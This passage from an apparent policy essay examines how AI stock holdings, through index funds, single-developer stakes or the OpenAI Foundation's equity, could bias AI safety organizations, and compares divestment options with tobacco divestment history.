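In the auditing experiments, working auditors had no money at stake and only imagined a client, yet their judgments still shifted toward what the client would want. If belonging to a side is enough to bias people, a charity's shares might affect its staff even when the staff gain nothing from them. By the same reasoning, selling the shares might not help much if the staff still feel they are on the developer's side because of friendships or shared plans.

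The risk of bias is probably greatest for the people who run the organization. A director who must cut three jobs if the endowment falls has a strong reason to care about share prices, and may also decide which tests to run and how to word the summary. An engineer who runs one of the tests may never think about the endowment. The risk also grows with the size of the stake. A small holding in an index fund would rarely affect anyone's job, but an organization that keeps half of its six-month reserve in one developer's shares could easily have to cut jobs if the price fell.

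### Research on AI companies' ties

Research on AI companies' influence has concentrated on funding, employment and the choice of topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias.

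This difference between companies and universities may show that working for a developer affects which questions people study. But companies also hire people to solve the problems they have, so the difference would probably exist even if no one owned shares. Employees of AI developers usually receive equity along with their salary, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also concerns what researchers study, whereas the medical trials concern what they find.

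No published study seems to have tested whether owning AI stock, personally or through an employer's endowment, changes what people conclude about an AI model. The field may be too small for the methods used in medicine, since only a few organizations evaluate frontier models and they rarely test the same model in the same way. An experiment like the one with the auditors would be easier. Researchers could give experienced evaluators identical records of a model's behavior, tell a random half that their employer owns shares in the developer, and compare how serious the two groups think the problems are. A few dozen evaluators would be enough to detect a large effect, though a small one could easily go unnoticed.

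## How much AI exposure a broad index fund already brings

For every $100 that a safety organization puts in a fund tracking the S&P 500, roughly $30 goes into AI companies, whether or not the organization meant to buy AI stock.

That figure counts the whole market value of eight companies that develop frontier AI or supply the chips and computing power for it. Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and AMD make chips. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop models, and Meta develops models. The S&P 500 weights below come from an undated table by Stock Alarm that was online by October 7, 2026. The weights for MSCI World, an index of stocks from 23 developed countries, come from MSCI (2026).

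| Company | S&P 500, early October | MSCI World, October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.57% | 5.25% |
| Microsoft | 5.82% | 4.11% |
| Alphabet (two share classes) | 5.45% | 3.28% |
| Amazon | 3.73% | 2.60% |
| Meta | 2.41% | 1.51% |
| Broadcom | 2.65% | 1.64% |
| Micron | 1.75% | under 1.3% |
| AMD | 1.57% | under 1.3% |
| Total | 32% | 18% to 21% |

These weights change quickly. The same eight companies made up 30% of the S&P 500 on August 18, according to Equibles' *S&P 500* (2026). Nvidia's weight had dropped to about 6% by November 6, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026), and its shares later rebounded by 31%. So 30% is a reasonable round figure, but it could be off by several points in any given week.

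The total also depends on which companies count. Adding Intel, Marvell, Oracle and three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment brings it to about 35% of the S&P 500. Apple would add another 7%, but it spends far less on data centers than the others, and its growth still comes mainly from the iPhone. Neither index includes TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. TSMC made up 1.68% of a wider index that includes emerging markets, according to an April factsheet (MSCI, 2026).

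### When Anthropic joins the indexes

MSCI scheduled Anthropic's entry into its global indexes for the close of November 30, and FTSE Russell, another index company, scheduled it for December 21, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) also gives December 21 as the expected date for its entry into the Nasdaq 100. Joining the S&P 500 will take at least a year, because a new member must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

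Anthropic's weight will be small at first, because most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. The shares sold in the IPO were worth about $95 billion at the first day's closing price, or 0.1% of MSCI World, so a $100 million endowment in a fund tracking that index would own roughly $100,000 of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq* reports Morningstar's view that the weight should climb as the lock-ups expire. If every share counted, Anthropic's weight in MSCI World would be about 1.9%.

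### Owning OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly

An index fund already owns part of both developers through their shareholders. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. The fund's indirect stake in a developer is

endowment × Σ (*w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × *V* / *M*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the fund's weight in company *i*, *s*ᵢ is the share of the developer that company *i* owns, *V* is the developer's value, and *M*ᵢ is the value of company *i*. The sum covers every company that owns part of the developer. Multiplying only the fund weight by the share owned would treat OpenAI as though it were worth as much as Microsoft.

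Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic early that year, according to court documents. Share sales since then have changed the percentages, so the table assumes 25% for Microsoft and 15% each for Alphabet and Amazon. It uses valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, and applies the formula to a $100 million endowment.

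| Stake | Share of the owner's market value | Indirect stake through an S&P 500 fund | Indirect stake through an MSCI World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 5.8% | $340,000 | $240,000 |
| Alphabet in Anthropic | 7.6% | $420,000 | $250,000 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 9.7% | $360,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | | $1.1 million | $740,000 |

The $30 million or so of AI stock already includes these amounts. They are slightly too high because they use MSCI's values for the owners, which leave out shares that don't trade freely. But *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD also bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Those purchases add a little more exposure.

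The MSCI World fund's indirect stake in Anthropic is about five times as large as its direct stake will initially be, so a charity that removed Anthropic from its fund would keep most of its exposure to the company.

### Market value and profit

If 30% of the index is in AI companies, less than 30% of its value may depend on AI. Almost all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earned large profits from software, advertising and shopping long before the AI boom and would keep much of that income if the boom ended.

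Suppose AI accounts for 90% of the value of Nvidia, 60% of the value of the other three chipmakers and 25% of the value of the other companies counted in the headline figure. Then about 16% of the S&P 500 depends on AI, half that figure. Changing the 25% to 10% lowers the result to 13%, and changing it to 50% raises it to 20%. The assumed percentages are guesses, and companies don't publish the data needed to replace them. AI's share is also hard to isolate, because a cloud business sells the same computing power to AI developers and banks, and a better advertising system may owe its success partly to AI.

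Current profit can also be a poor guide to what a share price depends on. Microsoft spent $39.4 billion on property and equipment in its latest reported quarter, double the amount a year earlier, according to finanzen.ch. If Microsoft gave up on AI, that spending would fall, which would reduce Nvidia's sales but might improve Microsoft's cash flow for a while. Microsoft's shares could still drop, because investors are paying for the profits they expect the spending to produce.

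The narrower estimate is probably more accurate for a charity worried about its finances. Someone worried about complicity might care more about the wider one, since a shareholder owns part of the whole company, including the part that trains models.

### The exemption for diversified funds

American conflict-of-interest rules mostly exempt index funds. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, but it lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect their integrity. Part 2640 of the Office's regulations exempts the holdings of any diversified mutual fund, with no dollar limit.

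A fund counts as diversified under this rule if it has no stated policy of concentrating in one industry, one business, one foreign country or the bonds of one state. The exemption for funds that concentrate in an industry is narrower. An employee can work on matters affecting companies in that industry only if their holdings in such funds total no more than $50,000.

Researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health follow a different rule, set by the Public Health Service. They must report an interest of more than $5,000 in a listed company if it relates to their work. They don't have to report income from mutual funds or retirement accounts, as long as they don't directly control the investment decisions. This exemption doesn't require a fund to be diversified, so it covers even a fund that owns only chipmakers.

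Such exemptions are reasonable because the investor doesn't pick the shares, and any one company is usually too small a part of the fund to matter. Agencies would also find it hard to hire without them, because so many people save for retirement through these funds. A safety researcher with $300,000 in an S&P 500 fund owns about $90,000 of AI stock, whatever their employer's endowment holds.

The argument about size has become weaker since the Office of Government Ethics wrote its fund exemption in the 1990s. By mid-2025 the ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500, the highest proportion since the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*. At Nvidia's early October weight in the index, an official with $1 million in an S&P 500 fund held about $86,000 of Nvidia through the fund. The same official could own at most $15,000 of Nvidia shares directly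 and still work on a matter such as a contract with the company.

Charles Schwab's *Exchange-Traded Funds Research* (2026) labels Vanguard's S&P 500 fund "Non-Diversified". That label has no effect under the ethics rule, which depends on the fund's stated policy rather than on how its money is spread. An S&P 500 fund would therefore qualify even if AI companies made up 60% of the index.

The exemption's reasoning still works well for judgments about one developer, but rather badly for policies that affect all of them. Suppose an evaluator with $100 million in an S&P 500 fund publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%. If Amazon and Alphabet lose only what their Anthropic stakes lose, the evaluator loses about $78,000, or less than 0.1% of its endowment. It's hard to believe that a loss this small would change a report. But if the same organization successfully campaigned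 for a law that cut the price of all AI stock by 40%, it would lose $12 million.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

An organization that wants less AI stock has several options. The table shows how $100 million would do in two invented years. In the boom, AI stock gains 40% and other stocks gain 8%. In the slump, AI stock loses 40% and other stocks lose 5%. Bonds earn 4% in both. All figures are before fees, and the last row also leaves out any interest on the short-sale proceeds.

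| Portfolio | AI stock | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 30% | +$17.6m | −$15.5m |
| World fund | 20% | +$14.4m | −$12.0m |
| S&P 500 without the technology sector | 19% | +$14.1m | −$11.7m |
| S&P 500 without the eight AI companies | 0% | +$8.0m | −$5.0m |
| Bonds | 0% | +$4.0m | +$4.0m |
| S&P 500 fund with the AI part sold short | 0% net | +$5.6m | −$3.5m |

Keeping the index fund is the cheapest choice. iShares charges 0.03% a year for its S&P 500 fund (iShares, 2026), or $30,000 on $100 million. But the organization still has a financial stake in the success of the AI industry as a whole. A world fund would make that stake about a third smaller.

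*Excluding technology* works much less well than its name suggests, because index companies put Alphabet and Meta in communication services and Amazon in consumer discretionary. The technology sector was 37.8% of the iShares fund on October 20. A fund without that sector would lose Apple but keep Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Because the rest of the fund would be smaller, those three would make up about 19% of it, and the indirect stake in Anthropic would grow by 60%, which would worsen the conflict of interest for an organization that evaluates Anthropic.

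*Excluding named companies* does what the board intended. A manager can hold the rest of the index in a separate account, and if that costs 0.25% a year, the extra fee on $100 million is $220,000 a year. The larger cost is falling behind other investors when AI does well. The portfolio trails the full index by three percentage points for every ten by which AI stocks beat the rest of the market. The board also has to decide which companies to exclude and revise the list as the industry changes.

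An equal-weighted fund, which puts about the same amount in every company, avoids most of the exposure to AI companies without needing a list of companies to exclude. The eight AI companies would make up less than 1% of the equal-weighted version of MSCI World. Its largest holding in January was 0.14%, against 5.48% in the ordinary version, according to MSCI (2026). The fund has to keep trading to restore equal weights, and it gives smaller companies far more weight than they have in the market.

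*Bonds* remove the exposure completely, and high-quality bonds usually fluctuate less than shares, but they are expensive for a permanent endowment. The iShares fund returned 15.3% a year over the ten years to September 2026, according to BlackRock's *iShares Core S&P 500 ETF* (2026), which would have turned $100 million into $415 million if the owner spent nothing. At 4% a year, it would have become $148 million. Shares could easily do worse over the next decade, but even a gap of three percentage points a year adds up to a large loss over 20 years. Bonds make more sense for a six-month reserve. Keeping $10 million in short-term bonds might cost $300,000 a year in lost returns, but the organization would avoid having to sell shares after a crash to pay salaries.

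*Offsetting the AI part* means keeping the index fund and selling $30 million of AI stock short, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. But when AI stock rises, the lender of the shares demands more collateral, and the organization may have to sell part of its fund to provide it. The organization also has to adjust the short sale as the index weights change. If the short sale became larger than the AI part of the fund, the organization would profit from bad news about AI, and its warnings would look like an attempt to push prices down. Even a perfectly sized short sale would be awkward for an evaluator to explain to a developer whose confidential models it was testing.

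Most evaluators have modest reserves and may need them at short notice, so short-term bonds are probably their best choice. The lost return is small, and they never have to argue about which companies count as AI companies. A large foundation that plans to spend over decades gives up much more return by leaving the stock market. If it objects to owning AI stock, it would do better to exclude AI companies by name than to buy a fund that leaves out technology.

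## Shares in one developer compared with shares in the whole sector

A charity that owns shares in one AI developer gains when that developer beats its rivals, while one that owns shares across the whole sector has little financial reason to care which company wins. Both lose money if governments slow the industry down. A sector fund therefore makes it easier for a charity to judge a single company fairly, but not to judge a proposal for a pause fairly.

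The table compares several ways to hold $100 million. In one column, an evaluator's report moves the developer's share price by 1% in either direction. In the next, a new rule hurts the developer's rivals, so its shares gain 10% and every other AI stock loses 0.5%. In the last, a pause in AI development cuts the price of all AI stock by 20%. The bottom two rows use Anthropic's approximate actual weight in each fund in late 2026, including what the funds own through Amazon and Alphabet. The other weights are invented.

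| Holding of $100 million | Report on the developer | Rule that hurts its rivals | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | ±$1 million | +$10 million | −$20 million |
| Sector fund, 5% in the developer | ±$50,000 | +$25,000 | −$20 million |
| Same sector fund, with another $100 million borrowed to invest | ±$100,000 | +$50,000 | −$40 million |
| Index fund, 1% in the developer and 35% in AI stock | ±$10,000 | −$70,000 | −$7 million |
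| S&P 500 fund, real weights | ±$7,800 | −$70,000 | −$6 million |
| World fund, real weights | ±$6,000 | −$40,000 | −$4 million |

The $10 million gain from a rule that hurts rivals resembles what David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking. If a law required safeguards that Anthropic already had and its competitors lacked, a charity that owned only Anthropic shares could profit from supporting it. The law might still be a good one, but the charity's support would be weak evidence of that.

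A rival's troubles don't always raise the value of a developer's shares. After a serious accident at OpenAI, governments might restrict every developer, and Anthropic's shares could fall too. A charity with Anthropic shares could therefore gain or lose from a harsh report on OpenAI, so readers can't easily tell which way to correct for any bias.

The loss from a pause is easier to predict. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) noted that federal requirements that slow the release of new models could hurt the industry's profits. Some people with a lot of money in AI are already spending to prevent this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave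 the group $50 million. Some critics suspect that safety grantmakers also avoid funding campaigns for a pause because their donors' wealth depends on AI, but they have offered no direct evidence.

News about one company can also move its shares for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in late 2026, its shares rose by more than 30%. Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback Triggers $2 Billion Windfall* reported that the Huang family's foundation, which owns about 59 million Nvidia shares, gained roughly $2.3 billion in a day. The same money in an S&P 500 fund with 6% in Nvidia would have gained about $140 million from the rally. Huang's return hardly changed how much safety work the world needs, so a safety funder with a single-company stake would have made a large gain unrelated to its mission, and could just as easily have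 made a large loss.

Anthropic's shares also diverged from the sector on their first day of trading. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US indexes hit seven-month lows that day. But only people who bought at the issue price made the 17% gain. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) put the first public trade at $111.50. Anyone who bought then was down about 13% by the close.

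### Should donors sell their Anthropic shares early?

Donors can't yet sell most of the Anthropic stock they have promised to charity, but they are already arguing about what to do when they can. In an online discussion before the IPO, one writer argued that safety donors should keep only a small fraction of their money in Anthropic. The writer thought that other AI investments could offer better returns, mostly through leverage, and that safety donors already depend so heavily on Anthropic that if it does well, they will all be rich and another dollar will do less good. The writer considered the argument about returns about five times as important, though some collaborators disagreed.

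AI safety organizations' expected funding depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. A supporter of early selling guessed that about 7% of Anthropic will eventually pay for AI safety work. At the November valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be about $105 billion, or ten times the assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. If Anthropic's shares halved, safety organizations would lose more than $50 billion of expected funding, and few other donors could replace it. Even donors who would never borrow to invest therefore have a good reason to sell some shares.

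The argument about returns is less convincing. The same supporter guessed that Anthropic will grow about 25-fold relative to the world's wealth before superintelligence arrives, while the average AI investment will grow 15-fold. On those figures, a donor who swapped Anthropic shares for an ordinary AI fund should expect to earn less. Selling has the higher expected return only because the supporter thinks leverage and skilled stock-picking could raise the 15-fold growth to about 400-fold. Others found this hard to believe. Leverage can wipe out investors even if events differ only slightly from what they expected, and the best opportunities may be too small for donors with hundreds of billions of dollars.

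A better version of the argument compares investments at the same level of risk, as Dickens did. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's shares are two to three times as risky as a fund of AI and chip stocks. Suppose they are 2.5 times as risky, the fund returns 14% a year on average, and a donor can borrow at 4%. The donor could match the risk of Anthropic's shares by borrowing $1.50 for each dollar of their own and investing it all in the fund, for an expected return of 29% a year. Anthropic's shares would be the better choice only if their expected return were higher.

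But in a month like July 2026, when the main chip index fell 21%, this donor would have lost more than half the endowment. One suggested substitute for Anthropic shares was Situational Awareness, the hedge fund whose lenders forced it to sell that month. A charity that won't borrow would still reduce its risk by moving from Anthropic to a diversified fund, but it might earn a lower return.

*Effects on AI progress and on donors*

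Another commenter said the suggested substitutes seemed much worse for the world than Anthropic shares. Others replied that buying listed AI stocks has very little effect on how fast AI advances. If so, keeping Anthropic shares also has little effect. One of those who replied made an exception for Situational Awareness, whose investments he thought probably speed up work on new chips. Hillebrandt had made a similar exception for start-ups.

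The commenter who had dismissed the effect of listed stocks was more worried about the effect on donors. Someone who invests in AI stocks has a reason to hope for a boom and play down the risks. Selling Anthropic shares to buy an AI fund doesn't remove this incentive, since a pause in AI development would cost the donor at least as much. To remove it, the donor would have to invest outside AI.

It's also unclear whether safety money will do more good if Anthropic leads the industry. Donors might get access to good models for research more easily. But Anthropic might also do safety work that a less careful leader would neglect, leaving donors with fewer cheap opportunities. The writer thought these effects were too small to affect the decision.

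*Control, price and timing*

Voting rights, which Karnofsky mentioned when asked about his wife's equity, gave Anthropic's founders an extra reason to keep their shares. The listing may have made this reason much less important. The Tech Portal reported that the founders now hold, through a joint company, one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. If those votes don't depend on how much other stock the founders own, they could sell or give away most of their equity and still control Anthropic.

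Large sales could lower the share price. The writer got a rough estimate from an AI model that selling 10% of the company over six months would lower the price by about 8%. Investors might also lose confidence if they saw the founders selling. Neither problem seems serious enough to justify keeping most of the stock indefinitely, since donors can spread out their sales.

In any case, anyone with more than 0.5% of the company faces a lock-up of up to 365 days, as the founders do. If Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake is close to the 0.8% that Forbes thought possible, the nonprofit that holds it may be unable to sell most of it until November 2027.

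### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity with the most AI stock, can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation had $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.4 billion on the equity alone, or 34 times what it gave away.

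The Foundation also gains extra if OpenAI grows very fast. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because the Foundation's resources will grow with the company. The money could fund work on AI's dangers, as in a mission hedge, but the Foundation has spent little of it so far. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of its stake.

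The Foundation's power over OpenAI comes from its governance rights, not the size of that stake. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office, the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

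When the committee and the company's board make decisions about safety, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the committee has to ignore how its decisions affect the Foundation's wealth. That may be hard if the committee's members are like the auditors who favored an imaginary client without being paid.

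The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The delays are evidence that a huge stake doesn't make a safety committee useless. But a brief delay may cost the Foundation very little, so these delays don't show whether the committee would permanently block a model worth tens of billions of dollars.

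*Two boards with mostly the same members*

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement with California, calls it "a structural conflict of interest". The same people have to protect the Foundation's mission and answer to the company's investors, who want a higher valuation.

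Kolter was the only OpenAI Foundation director who wasn't on the company's board until September 2026, when the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Christiano, the founder of ARC, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote. His appointment met California's requirement for a second such director about six weeks before the deadline.

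He and Kolter know a great deal about AI safety, but the committee's members are all part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and asked whether it knew before the attack on Hugging Face about OpenAI's earlier security failures. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack, but the committee's role before the attack isn't public. If the committee failed to act, a lack of staff or information could explain that just as well as the Foundation's shares could.

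Some directors also have their own investments. Sam Altman, who sits on both boards, has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. That conflict would remain even if the Foundation sold all of its OpenAI stock.

*The opposite criticism*

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that the Foundation's directors have too much freedom. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says they are hardly more constrained than the board that fired Altman in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign. Altman was back within days. Fried argues that the board that fired him put investors at risk and set back its own cause, because Altman stayed and the board members who cared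 most about safety left.

By Fried's reasoning, the Foundation's stake might be useful, because directors whose charity could lose billions will think carefully before they act. However, the same risk would give them a reason to hesitate when stopping a model was the right decision but an expensive one.

The Foundation could weaken this incentive by selling shares. Its power to appoint directors depends on the Class N stock, so it could probably sell much of its ordinary equity and keep control. Selling tens of billions of dollars of shares would be hard while OpenAI is private, but easier after a public listing. The Foundation would give up future growth on the shares it sold, but it would lose much less money if its safety committee halted a model.

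## What happened when health charities sold tobacco stock

Several doctors' groups, universities and foundations sold their tobacco stock in the 1980s and 1990s. They lost little or nothing at first by selling, and there is almost no evidence that the sales hurt the tobacco companies financially.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organization of doctors, banned cigarette advertisements from its journal in 1953. In 1968 it resolved to oppose smoking "with every means at its command". But The Wall Street Journal's *Doctor's Dilemma* (1981) reported that the AMA members' retirement fund owned shares in the cigarette makers Liggett, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds.

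Young doctors in the AMA had complained privately in 1978 that owning the shares was hypocritical. According to Blum and Daynard's *A Review of Divestment by Medical Organizations and Academic Institutions* (1994), the leadership replied that tobacco companies were expanding into other products and that the fund's managers had to seek the highest return. Both men campaigned for divestment, but newspapers of the time support the main events in their account.

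In June 1981 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to keep the tobacco shares in the AMA's pension fund (The Michigan Daily, *AMA refuses to sell tobacco stock*, 1981). After much public criticism, the AMA sold them for about $1.4 million (The Christian Science Monitor, *AMA divests itself of tobacco stock*, 1981). The whole fund was worth $113 million (Los Angeles Times, 1986), so tobacco made up just over 1% of it.

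The AMA wrote to every American medical school in 1986, urging them to get rid of their tobacco stock too. It could hardly have done that while it still owned the shares. But in 1997 its employees' retirement plan still invested in tobacco companies, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Embarrassing Matter of the AMA’s Investment in Tobacco Stocks*.

### Harvard, City University and Johns Hopkins

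Harvard decided to sell its tobacco shares in September 1989 and finished in early 1990. It had written to the companies in 1988 about how they marketed cigarettes in developing countries. Some didn't provide the information it asked for, and others disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease. The university's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (2024) explains that Harvard thought it couldn't change their marketing as a shareholder and didn't want to be associated with the companies.

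Derek Bok, then Harvard's president, gave a different account. According to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, he wrote in a 2024 book that his wife suggested the sale and that he acted on it later that day. He thought it would be "fruitless" to try to stop the companies from making cigarettes, but he didn't believe Harvard should make money from them. The two accounts could describe different stages of the decision. Neither includes an estimate of what the sale would cost.

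Harvard didn't disclose how much tobacco stock it had sold. *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco* (Lewin, 1990) reports an estimate by a Massachusetts health department official that Harvard's tobacco shares were worth about $25 million in 1987 and at least twice that by 1990. Blum and Daynard put the figure at $40 million.

The City University of New York (CUNY) voted to sell its tobacco shares in May 1990, the same month that Harvard's sale became public. A trustee told Lewin that the board hadn't known about Harvard's decision. Johns Hopkins, which has a large medical school, voted to sell the next year. Its trustees called tobacco stock "incompatible with the university's mission" of spreading information about preventing and treating disease. The Hopkins figure in the table comes from The Cancer Letter (1991).

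| Institution | Decision to sell | Tobacco holdings | Share of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1981 | $1.4 million | 1.2% |
| Harvard | 1989 | $40–50 million (outside estimates) | about 1% |
| CUNY | 1990 | $3.5 million | 6% |
| Johns Hopkins | 1991 | $5.3 million, including bonds | not reported |

Philip Morris tried to prevent the Hopkins sale. Two researchers who studied the company's internal documents found that it reminded both Hopkins and Yale of its donations and research grants. UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004) says the company alternately offered the universities more money and threatened to withdraw funding. Hopkins sold its shares and Yale kept them. A Yale committee had concluded that selling would be a "one-time symbolic act" and would end any influence Yale had over the companies.

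Selling the shares didn't end the universities' other ties to the industry. Harvard's public health school accepted research money from tobacco companies until 2002, and its medical school until 2004. Of the 95 medical schools that replied to a 1992 AMA survey, 52 took such money. A safety organization that sold its AI stock but still relied on donations from Anthropic's employees would be in a similar position.

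Most of the universities that sold tobacco shares seem to own some again. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that Harvard, Hopkins, Michigan and Dartmouth had moved at least some money into funds that don't exclude tobacco. Dartmouth had more than $225 million in an S&P 500 fund at the end of 2025. Only the University of California still appears to exclude tobacco completely, and it had to create its own index fund to do so. A safety organization that excluded AI stock could easily own it again after changing investment managers.

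### The Gates Foundation

In January 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Gates Foundation was investing in companies that harmed people it was trying to help. The foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles worldwide, including in Nigeria's Niger Delta. It had also invested $423 million in five oil companies responsible for most of the gas flares polluting the delta, according to a passage quoted by the Foreign Policy Association. A photograph in the newspaper showed a baby whose immunizations the foundation had paid for, in front of an oil plant that doctors said harmed children like him.

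The newspaper found that at least $8.7 billion of the foundation's $35 billion endowment, about a quarter, was invested in companies whose activities conflicted with the foundation's work or values. Piller's *Gates Foundation to weigh new limits* reports that the foundation first promised to review its investment practices, then said a day later that it didn't expect to change its approach but would consider further exclusions.

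The Gates Foundation's longer reply, *Our Investments* (2007), argued that judging companies would take time away from the foundation's grants and require expertise it didn't have. It asked, for example, whether a company should be ruled out if 1% of its output went into cigarette packaging. The foundation also thought that selling a tiny stake in a company would often go unnoticed.

The foundation still refused to own tobacco stock, because it excluded companies whose profits depended mainly on conduct it found "egregious". It admitted that the refusal had probably not affected the tobacco companies. Like Bok, it thought some profits were wrong to accept even if refusing them changed nothing.

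The Gates Foundation also excluded shares that would create a conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates, but it had no similar rule for its own conflicts. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, an article on conflicts of interest at health foundations, points out that the foundation owned shares in the drug company Merck while developing partnerships to test Merck's products. The article also cites advice that foundations shouldn't invest in companies that stand to profit from the foundations' work.

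The controversy had an unexpected result. It gave Roth Tran the idea for mission hedging, according to the AEA.

### What excluding tobacco cost

Time's *Kicking Butts Off Campus* noted in 1990 that tobacco shares had generally been a smart investment in recent years, and they kept doing well for much of the next quarter century. The University of California estimated in 2009 that excluding them had cost it $377.8 million. California's public pension system, which made a similar decision, put its loss from 2001 to 2021 at $3.7 billion, which is only about 0.7% of what the system was worth in 2024.

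*Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) compared nine large tobacco companies with the stock markets where they were listed. All nine beat their markets from 2008 to 2016 and then fell behind. Between 2016 and 2023, Philip Morris International lost 14% relative to its market and Altria lost 51%. An investor who sold in 2016 would probably have come out ahead, but one who sold in 2001 missed years of good returns.

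None of these institutions seems to have measured how much credibility it gained by selling. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff write that reputational benefits are "easy to claim but hard to prove". The AMA's sale ended an embarrassing contradiction, but no one knows whether more people quit smoking because of it.

Excluding AI stock would be a much larger financial decision than excluding tobacco. If tobacco is 1% of a portfolio and beats everything else by ten percentage points in a year, an investor without it falls behind by a tenth of a point. If AI stock in an S&P 500 fund did the same, an investor without it would fall behind by about three points. The gain from avoiding a crash in AI stock would also be about 30 times as large as the gain from avoiding a similar crash in tobacco.

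### Whether selling shares hurts a company

The campaign against apartheid in South Africa was much larger than the one against tobacco, and it provides the best-known evidence on share prices. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found little effect on companies with South African operations or on the country's financial markets. The campaign is a weak test of what a very broad sale could do. Only 155 American universities had sold any shares over apartheid by 1988, and two-thirds of those sold only shares in companies that refused to sign an anti-discrimination pledge.

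Divestment did cost some universities money. The University of Pittsburgh reported that its ban on investments related to South Africa, in place from 1987 to 1994, cost its endowment $2.5 million, according to the University Times.

The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied the same question in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They looked at how divestment affects a company's *cost of capital*, the return it has to offer investors to raise money. If some investors refuse to own a company's shares, the others have to own more of them. They will want a slightly higher return for the extra risk, which makes it more expensive for the company to grow. Berk and van Binsbergen put the effect of divestment at less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too small to change what companies do.

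A simplified model shows why the effect is so small. The extra return that the remaining investors demand is

(*P* / σ_m²) × *w* × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

- *P* is how much more the stock market returns than a safe asset, and σ_m is the standard deviation of the market's return.
- *w* is the excluded companies' share of the market, and σ is the standard deviation of their return.
- ρ is the correlation between their return and the return on all other shares.
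- *d* is the fraction of investors' money that refuses to own them.

The term 1 − ρ² matters because investors can replace one share with another that behaves similarly. If AI stock moved exactly like the rest of the market, nobody would need a higher return to hold more of it, and divestment would have no effect.

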